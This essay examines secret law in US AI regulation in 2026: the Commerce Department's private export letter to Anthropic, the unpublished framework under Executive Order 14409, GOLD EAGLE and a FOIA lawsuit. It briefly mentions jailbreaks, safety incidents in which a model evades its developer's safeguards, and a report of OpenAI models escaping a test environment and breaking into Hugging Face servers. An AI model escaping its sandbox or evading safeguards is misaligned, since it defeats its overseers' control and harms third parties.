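# Secret Law and the Risk It Poses in Confidential AI Regulation

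## What secret law is and who makes it

Secret law is law that binds people or officials but is hidden from the public. In the United States, the statute is usually public, and the secret part is an official interpretation that decides what it permits. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, for example, let the government obtain records relevant to a terrorism or foreign intelligence investigation. Until 2013, almost nobody outside government knew that a court had read it to cover vast numbers of irrelevant phone records as well, so anyone who looked up the statute would have been misinformed about what it allowed.

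Secret law can also arise wherever an official has the power to decide what a public text means and no duty to publish the decision. The question arose for artificial intelligence in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted two models made by the developer Anthropic by sending the company a letter. The letter relied on a new interpretation of export law, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

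### What counts as law, and as secret

Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University, defines secret law as "legal authorities that require compliance" but that the government has classified or otherwise keeps from the public. By this definition, a secret document counts as law only if someone has to obey it. The Federation of American Scientists, which follows government secrecy, quoted the definition when Rudesill's article on the subject appeared.

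In *The New Era of Secret Law*, a survey for the Brennan Center for Justice, Elizabeth Goitein (2016) defines law as a government pronouncement that officials treat as binding and that also sets a standard for future conduct, rather than ordering a single act. Goitein takes the second element from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how federal agencies make rules, which defines a rule as a statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect". The word "particular" has caused some confusion, and Goitein follows the scholars who take it to mean that a rule may address a very small number of people.

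In *Secret Law*, Jonathan Manes (2018) counts an internal document as law if it lays down general rules or principles that the relevant officials regard as binding on their own conduct, whether it is titled "opinion", "manual" or "memorandum". A memorandum that only tells someone to carry out a particular action is not law. Manes and Goitein agree that a law is still secret if the executive shares it with Congress or judges but the general public cannot see it.

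These differences matter most for a letter to one company. The letter is law under Rudesill's test because the company must comply. Under Manes's test, the command itself probably is not law, but the legal interpretation behind it is if officials would apply the same interpretation to the next company. Goitein's version falls somewhere between the two, because a standing requirement addressed to one firm does govern future conduct. For AI regulation, the interpretation matters more than the letter because it can remain in use after the letter lapses.

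The choice of definition also changes how much secret law there seems to be. Rudesill, in *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government* (2016), found 124 provisions in 68 statutes, passed over 36 years, that can reasonably be read as giving legal force to 94 classified documents attached to defence and intelligence bills. Robert Litt, then the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), rejected a similar claim about the annexes to intelligence bills, writing in *ODNI*, a reply published by the Federation of American Scientists, that they do not have the force of law at all. If Litt is right, a good part of Rudesill's total would not count as secret law.

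### How an interpretation comes to bind

In ordinary courts, interpretations of statutes become law through precedent. Statutes are general, so a judge has to decide what a statute means for the case at hand, and once an appeals court has decided, its interpretation becomes part of what the statute means for later cases. Inside the executive branch, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a unit of the Justice Department, does most of the interpreting.

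OLC's authority comes from the Attorney General. The Judiciary Act of 1789 required the Attorney General to answer legal questions from the president and the heads of departments, and the Department of Justice's *Office of Legal Counsel* page traces that duty through current statutes to the regulation that delegates the work to OLC. The statutes require the Attorney General to give opinions, but the opinions are binding largely because of practice. Officials treat a formal OLC opinion as settling the matter unless the Attorney General or the president overrules it. In February 2025 the White House (2025) wrote this principle into Executive Order 14215, which makes the legal opinions of the president and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees" of the executive branch in their official work.

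The Office of Legal Counsel's manual, *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), describes how the office works. An agency with a concrete legal question sends in its own analysis, two deputies review the draft answer, and the office's lawyers ordinarily give great weight to its past advice. If the president cannot remove the head of the agency at will, OLC will usually not issue an opinion until the agency has agreed in writing to follow it. Many of the questions are unlikely to reach a judge, and in those cases, according to the manual, OLC's advice "may effectively be the final word on the controlling law". The office also gives controlling advice in conversation and by e-mail, which leaves no formal opinion to publish.

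An OLC opinion binds the officials who deal with a private company but not the company itself, though the practical effect on the company may be the same. If the office concluded that export law covers AI models, every department that enforces that law would have to apply that interpretation, and a developer would first learn of it when officials made a demand based on it.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court) issues binding orders. The government applies for permission to conduct surveillance, and a judge usually hears only the government's side before ruling. The order permits the surveillance and can compel a phone or internet company to help. To grant it, the judge has to decide what the surveillance statute allows, and Goitein writes that this decision has the same legal force as the statute while the ruling stands. These decisions mattered less when the court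 ruled on individual cases. After the attacks of September 2001, it began to issue opinions that set the legal terms for whole programmes of surveillance, still usually with nobody present to argue for a narrower reading. The company's security-cleared lawyers might get to see an opinion, but they cannot tell anyone what it holds. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the government to review for release any ruling that contains a significant construction, meaning a new or important reading of the law. Rudesill points out that officials can still publish only a summary and keep the opinion itself secret.

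An agency can also make a binding ruling for just one company. Export regulations ordinarily apply to everyone who ships a listed item. But under one provision, described by Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can inform a particular person that a specific export now needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with foreign military intelligence. Lawyers call this notice an is-informed letter. It binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a similar product remains free to export. The letter that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use two of its models. Other agencies did not review the letter, and the head of BIS told a House committee that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The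 department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### Secret rules, secret facts and secret applications

Regulation can involve confidential information that is not secret law, and much of the argument about AI depends on distinguishing a rule from the facts officials apply it to and from the resulting decision.

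A secret rule is a standard that the people it concerns cannot read. For example, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is Executive Order 14409, directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models qualify. The order does not state the threshold, although the agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. The American threshold is certainly a secret general standard, but whether it is already law in the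 full sense is open to doubt, because the order makes participation voluntary and rules out any mandatory licence.

Secret facts differ from secret law because the rule is published and only information about a company or an operation is confidential. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most capable AI models, works this way. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what qualifies, including loss of control over a model that leads to injury and a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards. The statutory text on Counsel Stack requires the report to include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether it involved the developer's internal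 use of a model.

The public will not see these reports. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law but lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The reports are secret facts rather than secret law, because everyone can read the duty to report, the deadline and the definition of an incident, and can argue that they should be stricter or looser. The Office of Emergency Services would be making secret law if it told a developer in private that some class of events did not count as incidents, because that would change the statute's meaning without changing its text.

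In a secret application, the rule is public but the decision in a particular case is not, or not fully. On 26 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic again, this time to lift the licence requirement on one of the two models for "entities identified in Annex A" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that the recipients were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but that description would also fit many organisations left off the list. Outsiders could know that some organisations no longer needed a licence, but not whether the department had treated similar organisations alike.

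Manes offers a comparison from policing. Few people object when a judge seals a search warrant, because the police would find nothing if the suspect knew they were coming, but few would accept a secret doctrine on when the police may search. The comparison is persuasive, but it assumes that the warrant can be separated from the doctrine, and rulings addressed to a single company often apply existing law and make new rules at the same time. The June letter to Anthropic applied a published regulation, but it also introduced a new rule by treating remote access to a model as an export. BIS had for years told industry that remote access to cloud software is not an export.

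Secret law could reach AI developers through a confidential ruling, an exemption or guidance. A confidential AI ruling is an unpublished decision about what the law requires of a developer, such as the one in the 12 June letter. An exemption releases a named party from a requirement, as the 26 June letter did. Guidance is an agency's statement of how it reads a law or expects a developer to act, but does not order the developer to do anything.

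Companies rely heavily on guidance, though it may sound like the mildest of these. BIS's position on cloud software comes from three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. BIS writes such opinions to answer particular questions, but a whole industry has planned around these three, which it could do only because BIS posted them. If BIS had sent the answers only to the companies that asked, their competitors would have had to guess its position.

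### What the Freedom of Information Act reaches

The main legal tool for getting at any of this is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). One part of the act requires federal agencies to publish their general rules, policies and interpretations without waiting for anyone to ask. The Supreme Court has found in it "a strong congressional aversion to secret (agency) law". Another part lets any person request other records, which the agency must then hand over unless an exemption applies. Four of the nine exemptions matter here:

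- Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy.
- Exemption 3 covers information that some other statute requires or allows the agency to withhold.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone else, such as a company.
- Exemption 5 covers internal government communications that would be privileged in a lawsuit, chiefly deliberations before a decision and advice from lawyers.

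Since 2016, an agency that relies on an exemption must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm the interest the exemption protects, unless the law forbids disclosure outright. A requester whose request is refused can sue. The agency then normally has to produce a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 court case, which describes each withheld record and gives the ground for withholding it. For secret law, this index is often the most useful result of a lawsuit, because a person cannot argue for the release of an opinion without knowing that it exists.

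The act has large gaps. It does not apply to Congress or the courts, so nobody can use it to demand a classified annex from a committee or an opinion from the FISA court itself. It also excludes three narrow categories of law enforcement and national security records. When the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, asked OLC for a list of its opinions, the office replied that its answer covered only records subject to the act, and that the group should not infer from this whether excluded records existed.

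### How much secret law there is

Nobody has a full count of secret law, and the available figures come mostly from FOIA requests. Goitein used such requests, a lawsuit, interviews with officials and the public record. Goitein found that at least a fifth of OLC's opinions from 1998 to 2013 were classified when issued. At least 74 OLC opinions, memoranda and letters from 2002 to 2009, on subjects such as detention, interrogation and intelligence activities, were still entirely classified in 2016. Goitein also found that 25 to 30 FISA court opinions or orders from mid-2003 to mid-2013 remained classified although the Attorney General had deemed them significant, and that 807 of the agreements the United States concluded with other countries between 2004 and 2014, or 42 percent, were secret. Goitein presents the survey as partial because FOIA reaches only existing records and agencies do not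 keep track of their own secrecy.

Secrecy extends well beyond classified material. *Justice Department's "Secret Law" Still Prevalent, Documents Show* (Project On Government Oversight, 2017) examined OLC's lists of its unclassified opinions from January 1998 to March 2017. OLC had blacked out the title and date in 215 of the 535 entries, about 40 percent, mostly under Exemption 5. The share was nearly the same in a similar check in 2012. If a fifth of all OLC opinions were classified and OLC hid the titles of two-fifths of the rest, the public could not learn even the subject of about half of them from the lists. This figure is rough because OLC's public database, which held 323 opinions from the period, seems to include some whose titles were hidden on the lists and lacks others whose titles were shown.

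Litigation has since made more of the older opinions public. *Secret Law*, a page kept by the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, records hundreds of opinions first published because the institute sued, including 96 from the Nixon years, along with indexes of opinions written between 1945 and 1972. Because this material covers only what has been released, and most of it is decades old, it gives little idea of how many opinions from the past ten years remain secret.

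All these figures are minimums, because they leave out the advice that OLC gives by telephone and email, and the total number of its classified opinions is unknown. They also count every opinion equally, though one may authorise a programme that affects millions of people and another may settle a budget dispute between two departments. The figures also exclude letters that an agency sends to a single company, which is how the Commerce Department conveyed its reading of export law to Anthropic.

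## The unpublished US orders and rules on AI models in 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, states that it creates no mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a private letter that it needed a licence before foreigners could use two of its models. Bloomberg has since published the letter. Different officials run the two measures, under different legal authority. The executive order is public, but the framework that officials wrote to carry it out remains unpublished.

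### The letter of 12 June

The letter came from BIS, the department's export-control bureau, and concerned Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The public learned of it the same day, when Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* was written before the letter became public and was based only on Anthropic's description and press reports. Anthropic described an "export controls directive" that cited "national security authorities". It believed the government was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass the controls that stop a model from helping with illicit activity. It considered the particular weaknesses minor and common to other models.

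Commerce had restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everybody, presumably because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality. It had very little time. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government, later sued for records on the government's AI programmes. Its *Complaint* (2026) gives ninety minutes both as the time Commerce allowed and as the time within which access ended worldwide, so the actual deadline is a little uncertain.

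For four days outside lawyers had to guess the legal basis. Just Security reasoned that if the Commerce Secretary had issued the order, it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act is the department's main authority over "dual-use" exports (items with both civilian and military uses) and the basis for its "is-informed" letters. Just Security was right about both the statute and the form. But it had described the power to send such letters as aimed at weapons of mass destruction, and Commerce relied on other grounds in the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June.

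Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited, and neither is an obvious fit. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, covers military-intelligence activity by users from a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce applied it to all foreign nationals, meaning everyone who is not a citizen or lawful resident of the United States, as well as entities incorporated elsewhere. It therefore also cut off civilians from countries outside that set, such as Norway. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible.

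The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Commerce may have cited it to cover what the military-intelligence rule does not. But section 4817 also sets up a process for several agencies to jointly identify the technologies that need such controls, and it would matter a good deal whether they had done this for AI models before 12 June. The head of BIS testified that no other agency had to review the letter, but that does not establish whether the agencies had already identified AI models.

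Commerce had already used private letters of this kind fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. Those letters name specific customers, the government does not publish them, and they often come before a broader public rule. The letter to Anthropic named a product and denied it to nearly everyone in the world, including foreigners living in the United States, a breadth that Just Security called unprecedented. In May 2025, the same administration had announced that it would rescind the previous administration's "AI diffusion" rule, which put export controls on AI, because it said the rule would have stifled innovation.

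Outsiders could not tell why Commerce had picked Anthropic. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and some people suspected that the government was singling it out again. A more innocent explanation is that officials had learned of a jailbreak in these two models and acted on that information. If Anthropic was right that other developers' models shared the weakness, those developers needed to know whether Commerce would act against them next and how they could avoid it. Just Security suggested that Commerce publish guidance on the threat, how to address it, and how likely other models were to have the same problem.

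The restriction lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models. Protect Democracy describes the listed organisations as "trusted partners" designated by government agencies, but neither their names nor the criteria for choosing them are public. It also alleges that in late June OpenAI privately agreed with the government to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. The complaint makes this allegation "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff thinks it is true but cannot yet prove it.

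### Whether letting someone use a model is an export

BIS can require a licence only for an export or something the law treats as one. The letter covered "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and also the "release of the model" to a foreign national. Commerce therefore assumed, without arguing the point, that a person who types a question into Fable 5 and gets an answer has received the model in some legally relevant sense.

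The idea of a release comes from the rule on deemed exports. The Export Administration Regulations treat a "release in the United States of 'technology' or source code" to a foreign person as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a foreign engineer who studies the design of a controlled machine in an Ohio laboratory can take the knowledge home, even though nothing crosses a border during the study. The rule applies only if there is a release, so if using a model releases no technology or source code, Commerce had no authority under this rule to stop foreign persons in the United States from using it.

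BIS narrowed the meaning of "release" in a 2016 rule. It explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Potential access to technology does not count either, because it does not "reveal" the technology. Harvard Law Review concludes that BIS has traditionally understood release as the transfer of some artefact of the technology, typically source code.

The model consists of its architecture and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Both stay on the company's servers, so a customer of Fable 5 gets no such artefact. The customer sends text over the internet and gets text back. This looks much like the remote use of cloud software, which BIS had long told industry is not an export. The comparison also helps with users abroad, to whom the letter's language about "sending or taking" the model applied, because only Fable 5's answers cross the border.

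Commerce's best argument rests on distillation, in which someone asks a trained model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another model, which picks up some of the first one's abilities. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted capabilities from its models this way. Commerce could argue that access which lets a rival reproduce the technology amounts to a release of it, even if the rival never obtains the weights.

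Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code and convert it into object code, which computers run but people mostly cannot read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source. By the same reasoning, an answer from Fable 5 should not count as a controlled release just because distillation is possible.

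The comparison is good but not conclusive. Anthropic itself says that competitors already use distillation, which makes it more than the "theoretical or potential access" that BIS has excluded. But distillation produces a new model with its own weights, trained to imitate the original, and it is hard to call that a release of the original. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so at most it would justify limits on bulk use by organisations capable of training a model, whereas the letter barred any foreign national from asking even one question.

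Commerce had a stronger legal case for Anthropic's own staff. A foreign engineer who works directly with the weights has access to what the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in Harvard Law Review, calls "the actual technology item itself". The letter may therefore have required no new reading of the law to cover such engineers, but it did require one to cover the much larger number of people who only used the models.

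Anthropic might also have invoked an exception in section 734.7 of the regulations for software that has been widely disseminated. This fits awkwardly with the argument that users never receive the model, but Anthropic could argue first that use is not a release, so nothing has been exported, and then that if use is a release, it had already released the model to the public. Commerce could reply that selling access to a service under contract is not the same as publishing software, and that question is far from settled.

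Rozenshtein has suggested that the government could instead treat each answer as the thing exported. An answer might count as "technology" if it contained information necessary to develop some other item that the regulations control. This avoids the problem with release, because the user does receive the answer. But Commerce's letter named the models and did not mention answers or any controlled item they might help someone build. The letter also applied before anyone had asked the models anything, so it would still have restricted potential access.

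Commerce also could not rely on its published control list, which assigns categories of goods and technology to numbered entries. The AI diffusion rule would have created an entry for model weights, but the administration had rescinded it. Sanctions law is a possible alternative, because the Treasury Department already restricts some "cloud-based services" under its Russia sanctions. But those sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. A further order covers foreign threats to American information technology, but Harvard Law Review found that its drafters had aimed it at imports.

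Congress seems to have accepted that BIS may treat a release inside the country as an export, since it left that practice in place when it passed the 2018 act. Treating access to a service as a release goes a step further, and Commerce has the weaker side of that argument, judging by the public materials. Bloomberg's publication of the letter gave outsiders its text and citations but not the department's reasoning, so Harvard Law Review could only write about what Commerce "will likely argue". If government lawyers wrote a better defence of the letter, nobody outside has been able to test it, although Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

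### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The White House published the order in the Federal Register on 5 June. Section 3, on the release of the most capable models, gave officials 60 days to act, until 1 August. It assigned the work to the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. They were to consult several White House offices and the Commerce Department.

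Section 3(a) contains the classified benchmarking process and the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting others, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy for the president. The order gives a developer no right to see the assessment of its own model and no procedure for disputing the result.

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework with AI developers and lists three things they would be able to do under it:

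- ask the government to determine whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners, subject to rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure;
- work with the government to select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

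The order's 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, who get it before everyone else, although press accounts usually describe the period simply as the time before release. The order doesn't limit how long trusted partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer that followed every step could wait much longer than 30 days to reach ordinary customers, unless the framework adds a limit.

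Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This limit applies only to section 3. Elsewhere, the order preserves the authority that departments already have by law, including export control. Commerce could therefore impose a licence requirement on 12 June without contradicting the order's text, though a developer deciding whether to volunteer for the review would surely have noticed the timing. The text does not settle whether the framework is voluntary in practice. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer could not sue officials merely for departing from it.

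Section 3(a) of the order makes the benchmarking process classified, but section 3(b) does not describe the framework as classified. As written, the order would require secrecy for the test that determines which models are covered, but not for the terms on which developers take part.

### The framework that companies saw in August

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework "was complete by the deadline". According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, and officials were now talking to "many more" companies. When asked what the framework contained, the official declined to describe it, and acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, quoted by Protect Democracy).

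The next day officials met with the industry in Washington. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said that the White House had no plan to publish the framework and that only companies taking part would get the details. Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune the same day that the companies were reviewing "the current draft of the proposal". If that is accurate, the text may not have been quite final on 4 August, which later became relevant to whether the government could withhold it.

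Some in the industry disliked the arrangement too. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry that companies that had not been briefed would stay out of the review because they knew too little about it. Officials had also told the companies of their plan to promote the framework at a public event later in August, although they were declining to publish it.

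People who attended the briefings or heard about them have revealed some of the contents. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework applies to closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The developer of a closed-source model does not release it for others to download and run. Companies were to submit models as close to launch as possible, and various administration officials, rather than a single agency, would review them.

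If these reports are right, the framework departs from the order in ways that readers of the order could not have guessed. Under the order, coverage depends only on whether a model's cyber capabilities meet a threshold, as determined by the director of the NSA. The order does not exempt open models. It also refers to models "under development", which seems to mean an earlier stage than nearly ready to launch. Officials may have had good reasons for each change, and some changes may be smaller than they seem. For example, a group of officials could conduct the review and leave the final determination to the NSA. But a company that planned around the published order could now be wrong about whether its model is covered and when to submit it.

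The framework exempts open models, but the Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending it to them. Because the framework is unpublished, officials could make that change without public notice, and a small laboratory that releases open models might learn of it only if someone told it.

Even the companies that were briefed may not have learned much about the standard. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The unpublished framework may contain detailed rules, or it may mostly leave decisions to officials. If it mostly leaves decisions to them, publishing it would reveal less about how they decide than its critics hope. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the review tests for the kind of failure that occurred in July, when OpenAI models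 under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

The framework was still unpublished around 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

### GOLD EAGLE

The order also created a second programme, under which the Treasury was to form a clearinghouse for information about software flaws within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure (Section 2(d)). The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm which were real and help prioritise the release of patches. Advanced models make this more urgent because they can find flaws faster than anyone can repair them. Without coordination, companies scanning the same software may also duplicate each other's work.

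The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. Its press release described "a new operational model for cyber defense" that had already begun taking in vulnerabilities from across industries. According to Protect Democracy, the release did not identify the participating companies, the terms on which they had joined or the legal authority for the programme.

Much of the secrecy here is easy to defend. A list of unrepaired flaws in hospital or banking software is the sort of fact a government should keep secret. The terms of participation are different, since they would presumably set out what a company must hand over, what the government may do with it and who else may see it, and publishing them would not help anyone break into a hospital's systems.

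GOLD EAGLE also depends on a public statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. A senior official acknowledged at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the act were not renewed. The protections had lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. In August the Senate passed an extension to 11 December, while the House passed a spending bill without one. Members of Congress were voting on a law that the programme needed without any public account of how the programme worked. Protect Democracy points out that the act only shields those who share information and does not authorise anyone to set up a clearinghouse.

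### The lawsuit and the government's answer

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent the same request to BIS, the Treasury, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked first for the complete text of the framework, then for the names of participants, the terms of participation, the criteria for access and the legal authority for both programmes. Protect Democracy deliberately left out the benchmarks and thresholds that the order had classified, so that the government could not use them as grounds to refuse the whole request.

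Protect Democracy asked the agencies to expedite its request because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, and each release might pass through the review. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days. The science office asked Protect Democracy to submit the request another way, and BIS and the Treasury did not answer the request to expedite within the ten days the law allows. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, seeking the records and an index of any withheld material by the end of the month.

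By 15 September the science office had handed over the first records, 132 pages that were nearly all blanked out. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), they showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. On the same day the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four subjects: the text of the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

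ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October, in a letter with a Vaughn index that Protect Democracy has posted. The government had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page, maintaining that it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the contents of the index, which fall into three groups.

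| Withheld records | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authorities | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners (emails and one Commerce letter) | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

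The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had struck in September. The refusal did not necessarily breach that agreement. In mid-September, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, was expecting an agreement on a schedule for producing records, and a government can agree to a schedule and still claim exemptions when the records are due.

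The government's most surprising claim is that Exemption 1, which covers classified information, applies to the framework. A White House official had called the framework unclassified in August, but the government's October letter warned that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". The official may have spoken loosely, someone may have classified the document later, or a few lines in it may refer to the secret threshold. If the reason is those few lines, the government would ordinarily have to release the rest, and it is hard to believe that none of the seven-page document's paragraphs on confidentiality or intellectual property could be released without revealing the threshold.

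For Exemption 3, which depends on another statute, the government relied on the 2015 information-sharing act. That makes some sense for material about cyber threats that companies gave the government, but it is much less clear whether the act applies to terms that the government wrote for companies.

The government invoked Exemption 5, which covers internal communications, citing the privileges for presidential communications, deliberations and legal advice. A framework that was complete by 1 August looks more like the result of deliberation than part of it. The government could point to Forlini's report that companies were still reviewing a draft on 4 August. But the same report weakens the claim that the document was internal, because officials had gone through it with the companies it was meant for.

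The government has a better case for withholding the records on trusted partners. It said the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD. Exemption 4 is meant to protect that kind of commercial information, which a developer's competitors would want to see. But the government itself decided which customers to clear, and customer confidentiality does not explain why it should withhold the criteria.

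The earliest of these records is dated 25 June, the day before Commerce let the organisations on its list return to Mythos 5 and more than five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore already telling AI labs which customers could have early access when the rules for choosing them were, at best, still in draft. The index also refers to labs in the plural, which is consistent with Protect Democracy's allegation that OpenAI had accepted a similar arrangement in late June but does not prove it.

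The index lists no GOLD EAGLE terms. The agencies may not have given companies any written terms, or their searches may have missed them.

The government identified one record on legal authority, the draft executive order of 24 May, which the index describes as including a discussion of authorities between ONCD and OLC. The final order names no statute and invokes only the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) asserts that the process was set up without "legal authority of any kind". The complaint makes a narrower claim, alleging only that the government has not specified a statutory basis. The index supports the narrower claim, since lawyers evidently discussed the question before the president signed.

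As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the exemptions. Even if Protect Democracy wins its case outright, the legal reasoning might not be released. If OLC wrote a separate opinion on the framework, the only copy could be in the files of the Justice Department, which is not a defendant.

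## The view that binding legal interpretations must be public

Protect Democracy is suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the government withhold a good deal of information, including some legal interpretations. Many critics of secret law think the government should have to publish any legal interpretation it treats as binding, though they accept that it can keep operations and sources secret.

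### Fuller and Kutz on publicity

The best-known philosophical version of this view comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined an inept king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) summarizes the second as failing to publish the rules, or even to make them available to the "affected party" who has to follow them. Fuller held that a total failure in any one of the eight ways leaves a country without a real legal system.

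This claim is stronger than saying that secret rules are unfair. It grew out of a dispute with the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who treated whether a rule is law as separate from whether it is morally good. Fuller (1958) replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* that one of the chief issues was how best to serve "the ideal of fidelity to law". If people owe the law their loyalty, they must at least be able to find out what it is.

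Fuller accepted that hardly anyone reads the law, but thought publication was worthwhile even if only one person in a hundred took an interest, because the public could then criticise the law and notice when officials ignored it. In a passage that Goitein quotes, he warns that without publication there is "no check against a disregard of them" by the officials who apply the laws. Secrecy therefore makes another of Rex's failures more likely, in which officials announce one set of rules and enforce another. In *Secret Law*, the law professor Michael Dorf (2013) makes a similar use of Fuller to reject the idea that surveillance rulings can stay secret because only the government has to obey them.

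Fuller's position allows some secrecy. Goitein takes Fuller to mean that secret laws are not law at all, but Fuller's claim about legal systems concerns a total failure to make law public, and the United States still publishes most of its law. *The Many Faces of Secrecy* (Benjamin, 2017) also quotes Fuller conceding that the details of a law funding a new weapon might have to stay secret. The words "affected party" matter even more for AI, because they would let a government show a rule only to the people it concerns. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic, so if Anthropic was the only affected party, Commerce met Fuller's minimum, at least for the command itself. But Anthropic's customers lost the models the same day, and its competitors had to wonder whether they would be next.

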